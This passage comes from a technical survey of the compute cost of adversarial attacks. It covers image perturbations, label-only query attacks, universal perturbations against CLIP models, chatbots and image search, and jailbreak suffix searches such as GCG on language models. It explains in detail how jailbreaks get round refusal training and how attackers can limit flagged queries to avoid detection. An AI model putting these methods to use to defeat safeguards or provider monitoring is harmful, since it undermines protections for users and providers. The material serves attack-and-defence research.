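An optimiser uses whatever raises the surrogate's loss, including quirks that no other network shares. Extra optimisation steps can therefore improve the attack on the surrogate without improving it on the target.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) show how severe this can be in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. They tested FFT, an attack that computes a perturbation for each image to push it towards a chosen label. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate, FFT succeeded on 65.3% of attempts, averaged over seven families of ImageNet networks. They then replaced the surrogate with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can classify the same images. The success rate fell to 11.2%. CLIP differs from the targets in its training data, its training task and often its architecture, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused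 the drop.

A common remedy is to randomly change the image before every gradient step, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact positions. UnivIntruder, an attack by Xu, Dai and colleagues, slightly rotates, rescales and shifts the image, sometimes flips it, and covers three random rectangles. With these changes, it succeeded on 77.6% of attempts against ResNets trained on ImageNet, compared with 2.4% without them.

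### Ensembles and the cost per success

Another remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises their average loss,

(1/k) × Σᵢ Lᵢ(x + δ, y),

where k is the number of surrogates. A quirk of one surrogate raises only one of the k losses, so the optimiser gains more from patterns that several of them share. But every step now needs a gradient from each surrogate. PGD with 40 steps takes 120 forward passes on one surrogate and 480 on four of similar size.

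To decide whether this is worthwhile, the attacker can compare the cost per success, which is the cost of one attack divided by the transfer rate. The rates in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Surrogates | Forward passes per attempt | Transfer rate | Forward passes per success | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 10% | 1,200 | 9 |
| 4 | 480 | 35% | 1,371 | 1.9 |
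| 1 | 120 | 60% | 200 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 480 | 80% | 600 | 0.25 |

Using an ensemble of four surrogates saves compute only if it raises the transfer rate more than fourfold, which is impossible when attacks made on a single surrogate already transfer 25% of the time. In the first two rows, the ensemble takes slightly more compute per success but cuts the number of failures from nine to about two.

Failed attempts can matter more than the compute, because the target has classified each of those images correctly. If one image in ten gets past a filter for banned pictures, the filter blocks nine for each one that gets through, and the platform may suspend the attacker's account. The attacker usually can't check an image without sending it to the target.

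The calculation also assumes that success on any image is enough. An attacker who needs one particular image to work can't rely on an average, because that image may fail however many times the attacker recomputes the perturbation.

### Estimating a gradient from the target's outputs

An attacker can avoid surrogates by querying the target. Suppose the target returns its score for each label. The attacker queries it once with one pixel value raised slightly above the original and once with that value lowered by the same amount below the original. The difference between the two scores, divided by the difference in brightness, approximates that pixel's entry in the gradient. Estimating the full gradient for the four-pixel classifier takes eight queries.

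A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so at two queries per value, a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. Forty steps of PGD would take about 12 million queries for one image. The forward passes run on the target's hardware, so the attacker has to pay fees, wait for the results and risk being noticed.

An attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the image's values at once along a random direction u, instead of changing one value at a time. The attacker measures how fast the score changes along u and multiplies u by that rate. Adding up the results for q perpendicular directions gives an estimate of the gradient. If the image has d values, the squared cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is q/d on average. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction.

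Many services return only the label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls attacks in this setting hard-label attacks, as opposed to soft-label attacks, which use scores. Other papers call them decision-based. The attacker starts near a point where the label changes, takes a small step in each random direction and records only which side of the boundary it lands on. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the usual estimate as

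(1/n) × Σᵢ φ(x + δuᵢ) × uᵢ,

where n is the number of directions, δ is here the length of the small step, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still the original one.

Reducing each measurement to a sign loses surprisingly little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove that with q perpendicular directions the average squared cosine is

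(1/d) × ((2/π) × (q − 1) + 1).

With 200 directions in 150,528 dimensions, this gives a cosine of about 0.029, compared with 0.036 when the attacker can see exact scores. Without those scores, the attacker needs about 57% more directions to reach the same accuracy.

A cosine of 0.029 is far better than a random guess. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along any direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine. The shortest perturbations for AlexNet had an average ℓ2 norm of about 64. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.0026, so random noise should need a norm of about 25,000, which is close to the measured 20,000. The estimate from 200 labels would reduce the required norm to about 2,200, and one from 2,000 labels to about 700.

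### From 100,000 queries to a few thousand

A typical label-only attack repeats this estimate several times:

1. Start with any image that has the wrong label, such as another photograph.
2. Move it towards the original image, using binary search to find the point where the label is about to change back. Ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance.
3. Estimate the direction of the boundary there from random steps.
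4. Move along that direction, search for the boundary again, and repeat from the new, closer point.

The earliest such attack skipped the third step and moved at random. According to Salmani and colleagues, it needed more than 100,000 queries per image on ImageNet, and later attacks have cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues provide recent figures for ImageNet. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum, which means that each move also takes account of the direction of earlier moves. The table converts their average ℓ2 distances against Inception-v4 into the typical change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale:

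| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2020) | 21.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| ARS-OPT | 22.9 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse directions | 12.3 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Momentum alone helps only after several thousand queries. Drawing the random directions from coarse images of 56 by 56 pixels helps much more, because it reduces the number of dimensions, d, from 268,203 to 9,408. The cosine formula depends on d, so each query then gives more information about the part of the gradient in the smaller space. This works only if that space contains useful perturbations, and the results suggest it does.

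These attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker must find a direction that leads to one particular label. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, start from a photograph that already has the target label. For each pixel value, they record only whether the photograph is brighter or darker than the original image, then shift the original's value in that direction, using the same amount for every value. On ImageNet, about 10% of the directions chosen this way led to the target label at some distance, compared with 0.5% for directions based on photographs with other labels.

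Their method also adds noise to the photograph, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours to get more candidates, and tests each with one query. Once a candidate works, the method flips the direction of whole blocks of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. With one reference photograph and only the label visible, it succeeded on 17.1% of ImageNet images within 500 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000. Successful attacks took a median of about 645 queries. The permitted change was large, at a fifth of the full brightness range. With a limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images within 5,000 queries, but on only 5.7% against an adversarially trained model.

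The median leaves out failed attacks, which use most of the queries. Successful ImageNet attacks took 1,169 queries on average, but the other 59.8% of attempts each used the full 5,000, so the attacker needs about 8,600 queries per success. An attacker who doesn't mind which images succeed can reduce this by giving up on each image after 500 queries. Since 17.1% of attacks succeed by then, each success would take at most 500 / 0.171, or about 2,900 queries, on average. Increasing the number of reference photographs to 30 raised the success rate within 5,000 queries to 77.4%.

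### Queries that cost more than others

Near the boundary, about half of an attacker's queries still get the original label. If that label is "banned", those queries are the ones that put an account at risk. Salmani and colleagues therefore count the total cost as

c × (queries with the original label) + (all other queries),

where c says how many times more expensive a flagged query is.

With c at 1, binary search is the most efficient way to find the boundary. With a larger c, the attacker should start from the adversarial side and test a point only 1/(c + 1) of the way across the remaining interval, so that most tests stay on that side. For the same reason, Salmani and colleagues take their random steps around a point slightly on the adversarial side of the boundary, and give more weight to the rare steps that cross back. In some settings, these changes reduced the total query cost by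 up to 40%.

Earlier "stealthy" attacks ignored how many unflagged queries they made. Salmani and colleagues estimate that such an attack could make around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. A provider can also detect or limit large numbers of similar queries.

### Using a surrogate to save queries

A surrogate that is too poor for a transfer attack can still greatly reduce the number of queries a query attack needs. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, the formula for label-only estimates implies that an attacker without the surrogate would need about 2,400 random directions to get an equally good estimate in 150,528 dimensions.

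PARS-OPT, the version of ARS-OPT that uses surrogates, includes each surrogate's gradient among the directions it tests and uses the target's labels to decide how much to rely on it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues tested this against a large CLIP model, counting an attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was below about 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. After 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 30.7% of images without a surrogate and 78.8% with two. With two surrogates, it had already succeeded on 48.7% after 2,000 queries. The attacker has to compute gradients on both surrogates in every round, but does so on their own machine, where the target's owner can't see the computation.

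### X-Transfer: one perturbation for many images and models

The attacks described so far either fit the perturbation to one image or compute it on one network. A universal perturbation computed on an ensemble of networks avoids both restrictions. Huang and colleagues built such an attack, X-Transfer, against CLIP models.

A CLIP model contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers reuse these encoders in many vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. X-Transfer searches for a single perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than 12 out of 255 and makes the embedding of x + δ as different as possible from the embedding of x, on average over ImageNet photographs x and many encoders. The search needs no labels.

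Computing a gradient for every encoder at every step would be expensive, so the attack chooses a few each time with a bandit rule. Such rules come from the problem of a gambler who must divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder i gets the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of how similar the two embeddings still are for that encoder, nᵢ is how often the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation doesn't yet fool. The second favours those that the attack has neglected. After 100 choices, it adds 1.36 for an encoder chosen five times and 0.68 for one chosen twenty times.

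Huang and colleagues used 16, 32 or 64 candidate encoders and chose 4, 8 or 16 of them at each step. They tested the perturbations on models that were not among the candidates. They define success as the relative fall in performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

| Test | 1 encoder | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 9 encoders and 8 datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
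| Finding the image that fits a caption, 9 encoders | 34.5% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Describing images, BLIP2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Describing images, LLaVA-7B | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Answering questions, LLaVA-7B | 17.8% | 23.5% | 30.2% | 31.5% |

The same perturbation works across images, datasets, models and tasks, though much less well on some models than on others. On a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, the 64-candidate version reduced MiniGPT-4's performance by only 4%. The larger collections also used more encoders per step, so some of their advantage may come from extra compute.

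Variety among the encoders accounts for most of the gain. When Huang and colleagues chose four of the 16 candidates at random, the success rate on classification was 66.9%, only slightly below the 69.2% they got with the bandit rule. An attacker also doesn't need to run all 16 encoders at every step, because choosing one per step worked about as well and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.0.

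The targets had much in common with the surrogates. All nine test encoders were CLIP models or close variants, and one was a larger version of a candidate surrogate, made with the same recipe and training data. Encoders with adversarial training were much more resistant to the attack. On two of them, the perturbation reduced classification performance by 13.4% and 6.6%.

The setup takes one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. With four encoders per step, that is about 20 million forward passes, including those for the unaltered images. Attacking about 170,000 images with 40-step PGD on a single surrogate would use as much compute. But an attacker may not need to run the setup, because Huang and colleagues have published a collection of finished perturbations.

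### UnivIntruder: one public model and a list of labels

X-Transfer mostly attacks models related to its surrogates. UnivIntruder, the attack by Xu, Dai and colleagues, uses a single public CLIP model against ordinary classifiers and commercial services. It makes no queries to the target and uses none of its training data. The attacker needs the names of the target's labels and a public collection of pictures, which don't have to show the same kinds of object as the training data.

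CLIP places captions in the same space as pictures, so the attacker can use the label names as a guide. UnivIntruder computes how the perturbation moves a picture's embedding,

E(x + δ) − E(x),

and compares this with the direction from a caption for the picture's own label to one for the target label, such as "hen". It adjusts δ until the two directions match, and until δ matches the directions towards the other labels less well. Using differences cancels out whatever the public pictures have in common. If they all have a blue tint, for example, both embeddings contain it and the subtraction removes it.

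The optimisation runs for 5,000 steps on batches of 64 images, which takes about 1.3 million forward passes. With ε set to 32 out of 255, a change people can usually see, the resulting universal perturbation made ImageNet networks choose the target label for 69.7% of images on average. On CIFAR-10, halving ε lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

Xu, Dai and colleagues then tested an ε of 16 on commercial services, with 100 images for each:

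| Service | FFT | UnivIntruder |
|---|---|---|
| Google image search | 8% | 53% |
| Baidu image search | 23% | 84% |
| Taobao image search | 16% | 68% |
| JD image search | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |

These success rates count partial matches, including search results that only resembled the target or came from a related category, and chatbot replies that named both the real object and the hen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only the hen for 52% of images, GPT-4 for 34% and GPT-4o for 16%. GPT-4o also described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer in 24% of cases. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer models.

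The perturbation also gives a query attack a better starting point. Xu, Dai and colleagues used it to start a label-only targeted attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, again with an ε of 16. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half the images needed 12 or fewer. An attacker who gave up on the other half could make no more queries than an ordinary user.

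## Language models: the cost of searching over text for each prompt

Attacks on images rely on changing pixels slightly, but an attacker can't make such small changes to text. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only add, remove or swap whole tokens. Researchers call an attack a jailbreak if it gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Most automated jailbreak attempts leave the request as it is and append a string of extra tokens, known as a suffix.

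### Why the gradient can only suggest replacements

A language model converts each token into an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding's numbers. If a suffix contains token a and the attacker considers replacing it with token v, the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of the change in the loss:

(E_v − E_a) · ∇L,

where E_a and E_v are the two embeddings. The estimate is only reliable for short distances, and tokens are far apart. Suppose embeddings have a single number u, the loss is (u − 1)², and the current token sits at u = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. Two replacements are available, at 0.8 and at 3. The estimate predicts that the first will lower the loss by 1.6 and the second by 6. In fact the first lowers it to 0.04 and the second raises it to 4. With a pixel, the attacker would move to 0.1 and compute the gradient again, but no token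 has the embedding 0.1.

The attacker therefore has to test replacements by running the model. Testing all of them would take too long, since a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single replacements. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, combined the two approaches in greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Each step has three parts:

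1. Compute one gradient and use it to shortlist promising replacements at every position.
2. Draw a sample from the shortlist and run the model on each sampled suffix to find its true loss.
3. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by complying. Zou and colleagues describe the forward passes in the second part, which test replacements, as "by far the dominant computation". They also found that success depends on how an attacker uses those passes. In a test that required the model to output an exact string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings. An earlier method that made the same number of forward passes, but tried replacements at only one position per step, succeeded on 25%. Two methods that relied on gradients without testing replacements in this way never succeeded.

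GCG selects suffixes by their true loss, so the gradient it uses to propose them can be crude. Ciosek and colleagues replaced that gradient with their linear prediction, which had roughly halved the success rate of one-step attacks on the embeddings of two Qwen models. It made almost no difference to GCG on one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, where the search succeeded on 50.9% of HarmBench requests with predicted gradients and 49.4% with true ones. Random suffixes succeeded on 5.9%. The search also ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients, a larger gain than the operation count would suggest, because the backward pass accounts for only about 2% of the arithmetic in a step that tests 128 candidates.

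### The compute in one step

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared GCG with two cheaper attacks by counting floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass takes about 2 × N × L of them, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L the number of tokens it processes. One step of GCG then takes

(128 + 3) × 2 × N × L_opt + 2 × N × L_gen + 2 × N_J × L_J.

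The first term covers 128 candidates and one gradient. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as three forward passes, two for the backward pass and one for the extra work of ranking tokens. L_opt is the length of the request and suffix, about 100 tokens. The second term covers writing a reply of L_gen tokens. The third covers the judge, a separate model with N_J parameters that reads the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded.

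For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first term is 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100, or about 210 trillion operations (210 TFLOPs). The other attacks don't have this term. One picks at random from eight handwritten templates that wrap the request in other text. The other, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. With a reply of 250 tokens and a judge that reads 2,000, both within the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, the formula gives:

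| Part of one step | GCG | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and gradient | 210 TFLOPs | none |
| Reply | 4 TFLOPs | 4 TFLOPs |
| Judge | 32 TFLOPs | 32 TFLOPs |
| Total | 246 TFLOPs | 36 TFLOPs |

The judge accounts for almost nine tenths of the compute for a template, but an attacker who reads the replies personally doesn't need one. A GCG step takes 7 times as much compute as a template when the judge is included, and over 50 times as much when it isn't.

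### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack for up to ten steps per request and stopped as soon as it succeeded. For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the risk (the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded) against the average compute spent per request. Their main measure is the compute at which this risk-compute curve first reaches 50% risk.

Suppose an attacker targets four requests. The attack succeeds on the first at step 1, on the second at step 2 and on the third at step 5, and it never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of two steps per request, the attack succeeds on half the requests and uses 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 steps. The compute to 50% risk is 1.75 steps, the average over all four requests, including the two failures. The compute per success is twice that, 3.5 steps, because only two of the four attacks succeed.

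They tested ten models on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100), and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Four of the models are successive stages of Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model: the base model, then supervised fine-tuning on example replies (SFT), then training on pairs of better and worse replies (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The table gives the compute to 50% risk on HarmBench, in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps where an attack never got that far:

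| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3 SFT | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 |
| Tulu3 DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

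On Tulu3 DPO, GCG needs about 13 times as much compute as templates, and after ten steps it has succeeded on fewer requests, 52% compared with 67%. An attacker limited to ten steps would have no reason to choose GCG on that model. Other researchers run GCG for hundreds of steps, though, so "never" means only that the attack didn't reach 50% in its first ten. At 210 TFLOPs per step, 500 steps on one request would take about 105,000 TFLOPs.

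Tulu3 was hardest to attack after SFT, and both later stages of training left it less resistant. The extra safety training in SafeRL slightly raised the compute that templates needed, but it made GCG more successful (67% after ten steps, up from 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which were in natural language and unlike the strings that GCG finds. Resistance also varied with the subject of the request. For SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much compute for harassment, the hardest HarmBench category, as for cybercrime, the easiest.

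Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rises 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against GCG. But most of the increase may simply reflect the larger model having 14 times as many parameters, so that each candidate takes 14 times as much compute to test. The defender's compute for every ordinary request rises by the same factor. If the judge's compute is left out, the larger model being harder to fool accounts for only a factor of about 1.4. Templates avoid most of the increase because they need only one reply per attempt and the judge stays the same size.

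### Totals that the formula does not produce

Most of the totals in the table are too small to come from the formula. Every request takes at least one step, and a GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 210 TFLOPs before counting the reply and the judge, but the total for the Tulu3 base model is 59.3 TFLOPs. For templates, the judge alone should use at least 29 TFLOPs per attempt, but seven of the nine totals are lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report that counting the gradient as one forward pass more or less changes the compute for a step by 5% for the smallest model, but with 128 candidates the change should be below 1%.

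Average efficiency, a second measure, has a similar problem. It is defined as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the total compute, which gives an average risk. But the results are reported as risk per unit of compute, which is what the measure is meant to show.

The ratios between attacks still hold if the same error affects every attack, but not if it affects only the candidates or only the judge. JailbreakBench gives almost identical ratios (13 for GCG against templates on Tulu3 DPO, and 20 and 2.7 for model size), but these come from the same accounting, so they don't show whether the error distorts the ratios. The running times are better evidence. One pass over HarmBench on a single graphics processor took 3 to 10 hours for GCG and half an hour to an hour for the other attacks. GCG therefore takes several times as much computation, though the factor of 13 is uncertain.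 Even so, it takes only one to three minutes per request.

### Suffixes computed on another model

GCG needs the model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to compute the suffix on a surrogate. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the target. The transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests, or about 6.7 attempts per success, and on 6% of JailbreakBench requests, or about 17 attempts per success. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more compute on the surrogate would not have helped.

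The paper's description of the experiment gives the surrogate as Tulu3 DPO, which has 8 billion parameters, but its results give it as Qwen2.5, which has 0.5 billion. The conclusion that transfer takes an attacker only a fraction of the compute of a direct attack depends on which surrogate was used. By the formula, ten steps of search take about 130 TFLOPs on the small surrogate and 2,100 on the large one. At 6.7 attempts per success, each success takes about 900 TFLOPs on the small surrogate or 14,000 on the large one. A direct ten-step search on an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeds half the time, as GCG did on Tulu3 DPO, takes at most 4,200 TFLOPs per success. Transfer therefore saves compute with the small surrogate but not with the large one.

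Compute may also be a poor measure of an attack's efficiency when the target model is closed. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) object that outsiders don't know how many operations such a model uses, and that two attacks with equal FLOPs can draw very different numbers of refusals. They count calls to the target instead, because providers limit calls and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Simple attacks also do well by this measure. A set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on average on 90.7% of HarmBench requests across five models, with at most eight calls per request. Six of the seven attacks that used a language model to write prompts did worse, even with 100 calls.

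### One suffix for many prompts

An attacker can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues do this by adding up the losses for a set of prompts, starting with one prompt and adding the next whenever the current suffix works on all the prompts so far. Every candidate suffix needs a forward pass for each prompt in the set, so once all n prompts are included, a step takes n times as much compute as it does with one prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) describe the compute as matching that of n separate searches.

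As with universal image perturbations, a shared search starts to save computation after n / s prompts, where s is the share of later prompts on which the suffix works, but n is far smaller here. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, computed a suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200. Their best version of GCG succeeded on 78.7% of the test requests on Llama-2-7B, the model used for the search. The shared search therefore starts to save computation after 20 / 0.787, or about 25, prompts, compared with tens of thousands of images for the 2017 algorithm for universal perturbations. The number is smaller because 20 examples are enough and each separate search takes a lot of computation.

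Xiao and colleagues ran ten short searches instead of one long one and continued only the four most promising. They judged a suffix partly by the requests on which it did worst, because an average can keep improving on requests that already succeed. Ordinary GCG took 471 minutes and succeeded on 43.7% of requests, while the new version took 195 minutes. Both make 500 updates in total, so splitting the search does not by itself explain the speedup. The prompts also contain a fixed handwritten instruction, which may account for some of the successes.

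The suffix worked unevenly on other models, succeeding on 93.2% of requests on Mistral-7B, 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 7.2% on Gemma-7B. Zou and colleagues had seen the same unevenness in 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models were vulnerable because one of their surrogates, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's replies.

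A perturbation shared across images must be larger than one made for a single image, or it fails more often, but a shared text suffix can do better. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of each answer to a fixed question and writes no text. They never let the suffix mention the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. Their search uses no gradients. It makes random word-level edits and keeps those that raise the probability of the wrong answer. It uses up to 2,000 queries per document, which takes about two minutes. Searching for a shared suffix takes ten queries per candidate instead of one, because the search scores each candidate on ten documents.

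Searching separately for each document changed the answer for 58 of 180 documents, or 32%. A single suffix per dataset changed it for 43% of documents not used in the search, and needed no further queries. Each approach did better on six of the study's twelve datasets. One suffix, found on computer science papers, changed the answers for 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets with different questions.

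The best suffix for a document works at least as well on it as any shared suffix of the same length, so the separate searches must often have failed to find the best one. A search over text can get stuck at a suffix that no small edit improves, and scoring candidates on ten documents may make this less likely. For this kind of attack, a shared suffix can take less compute to find and also work better.

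### Why some suffixes work on many prompts

A suffix can work on many prompts even when the search used only one. Ben-Tov and colleagues computed 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of these, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

They traced the difference to attention, the operation by which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Just before the reply, chat software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark where it should begin. Attention adds a vector Y to the model's values at the last of these, and Y is the sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens. If the suffix contributes the part S, its dominance is

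(S · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the request and everything else.

GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in successful attacks the request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It would naturally explain why a suffix might work on many requests, since the model's reply then depends less on the request. Universal image perturbations dominate a network's output in a similar way.

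Two experiments support a causal link between hijacking and success. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the final tokens, attacks that had succeeded almost always failed. When they copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded. The link between hijacking and universality is weaker. A suffix's dominance in one of the model's middle layers correlated at 0.55 with the share of requests on which it worked, so other factors must matter too.

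Rewarding this effect during a search on one request made the suffixes more general without using extra compute. The average share of requests on which they worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared ten of these suffixes with one suffix computed on all ten requests together, which takes the same compute. In eight of nine comparisons, at least one of the ten outperformed the shared suffix. Even with ordinary GCG, this happened in five of nine. An attacker may therefore do better to run several single-request searches and keep the best suffix, although identifying it requires testing each one on a range of requests.

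### Sampling suffixes from a learned distribution

A generator can remove the search, as it does for images. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes from a collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues had published. GCG had found these suffixes on three models. The network learns to compress each suffix into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the suffix from that list. After training, it turns random lists of numbers into new suffixes, which don't depend on the request.

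On Llama-2-13B, GCG took 367 seconds per prompt, while the generator produced 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds. The comparison flatters the generator, because GCG had one try at each prompt and succeeded on 22%. With one try, the generator succeeded on 5%. Its success depends on the number of suffixes that the attacker sends:

| Suffixes tried per prompt | Measured success | Expected if each had an independent 5% chance |
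|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates stay close to those for independent draws. The attacker succeeds by trying many weak suffixes from the generator, which hasn't found a few reliable ones. This shifts the work from searching for suffixes to querying the target. The queries take little compute, since 100 replies of 250 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model need about 650 TFLOPs, less than two steps of GCG on the same model. But the target may refuse dozens of requests before it answers one, and a provider can see every refusal.

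Rajput and Subramanyam give a mathematical reason to expect the generator to work. The average success rate of its suffixes differs from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound is correct but too loose to predict how well new suffixes work. The training distribution consists of 1,686 strings, so if the generator mostly writes strings outside that set, the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any success rate.

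An attacker who had to build the training collection would need about 1,700 searches before producing the first sample, so the generator would save compute only after roughly that many prompts. An attacker who uses a published collection skips these searches but is limited to the patterns in that collection. About three quarters of its suffixes come from a single model. With 100 tries per prompt, the generator succeeded on 99% of prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. Rajput and Subramanyam expect that as developers change their safety training, attackers will have to collect new suffixes and retrain the generator.

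## Defences that try to make the attacker's optimisation harder

A defender who can't remove a model's mistakes can try to make them more expensive to find. For an attack that uses gradients, the compute per success is roughly

T × S × G / p,

where T is the number of steps, S is the number of gradients that the attacker averages at each step, G is the compute for one gradient, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. Forty steps of PGD on an ordinary network take 40 × 1 × 3 = 120 forward passes if every attempt succeeds. Defenders hide the gradient to bring p close to zero. Random changes to the input raise S, and cleaning the input with a generative model before classifying it raises both S and G. Secret weights force the attacker to use a surrogate, which lowers p, or to send queries, which a provider can count and limit.

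### Gradients that an optimiser can't use

A defence can stop a gradient attack without correcting any of the model's mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had reportedly withstood white-box attacks, though none came with a proof. Seven depended on gradients that an optimiser couldn't use, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

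The group found three causes and a remedy for each. **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the four-pixel classifier rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1 before computing the sum. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. But the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and use the classifier's weights. With ε at 0.06, the pixels move to 0.74, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.56. The classifier rounds them to 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the sum falls from 0.3 to −0.5. Without rounding, it would fall only to −0.18. The rounding protects the image when ε is 0.04, but it makes the attack stronger when ε is 0.06.

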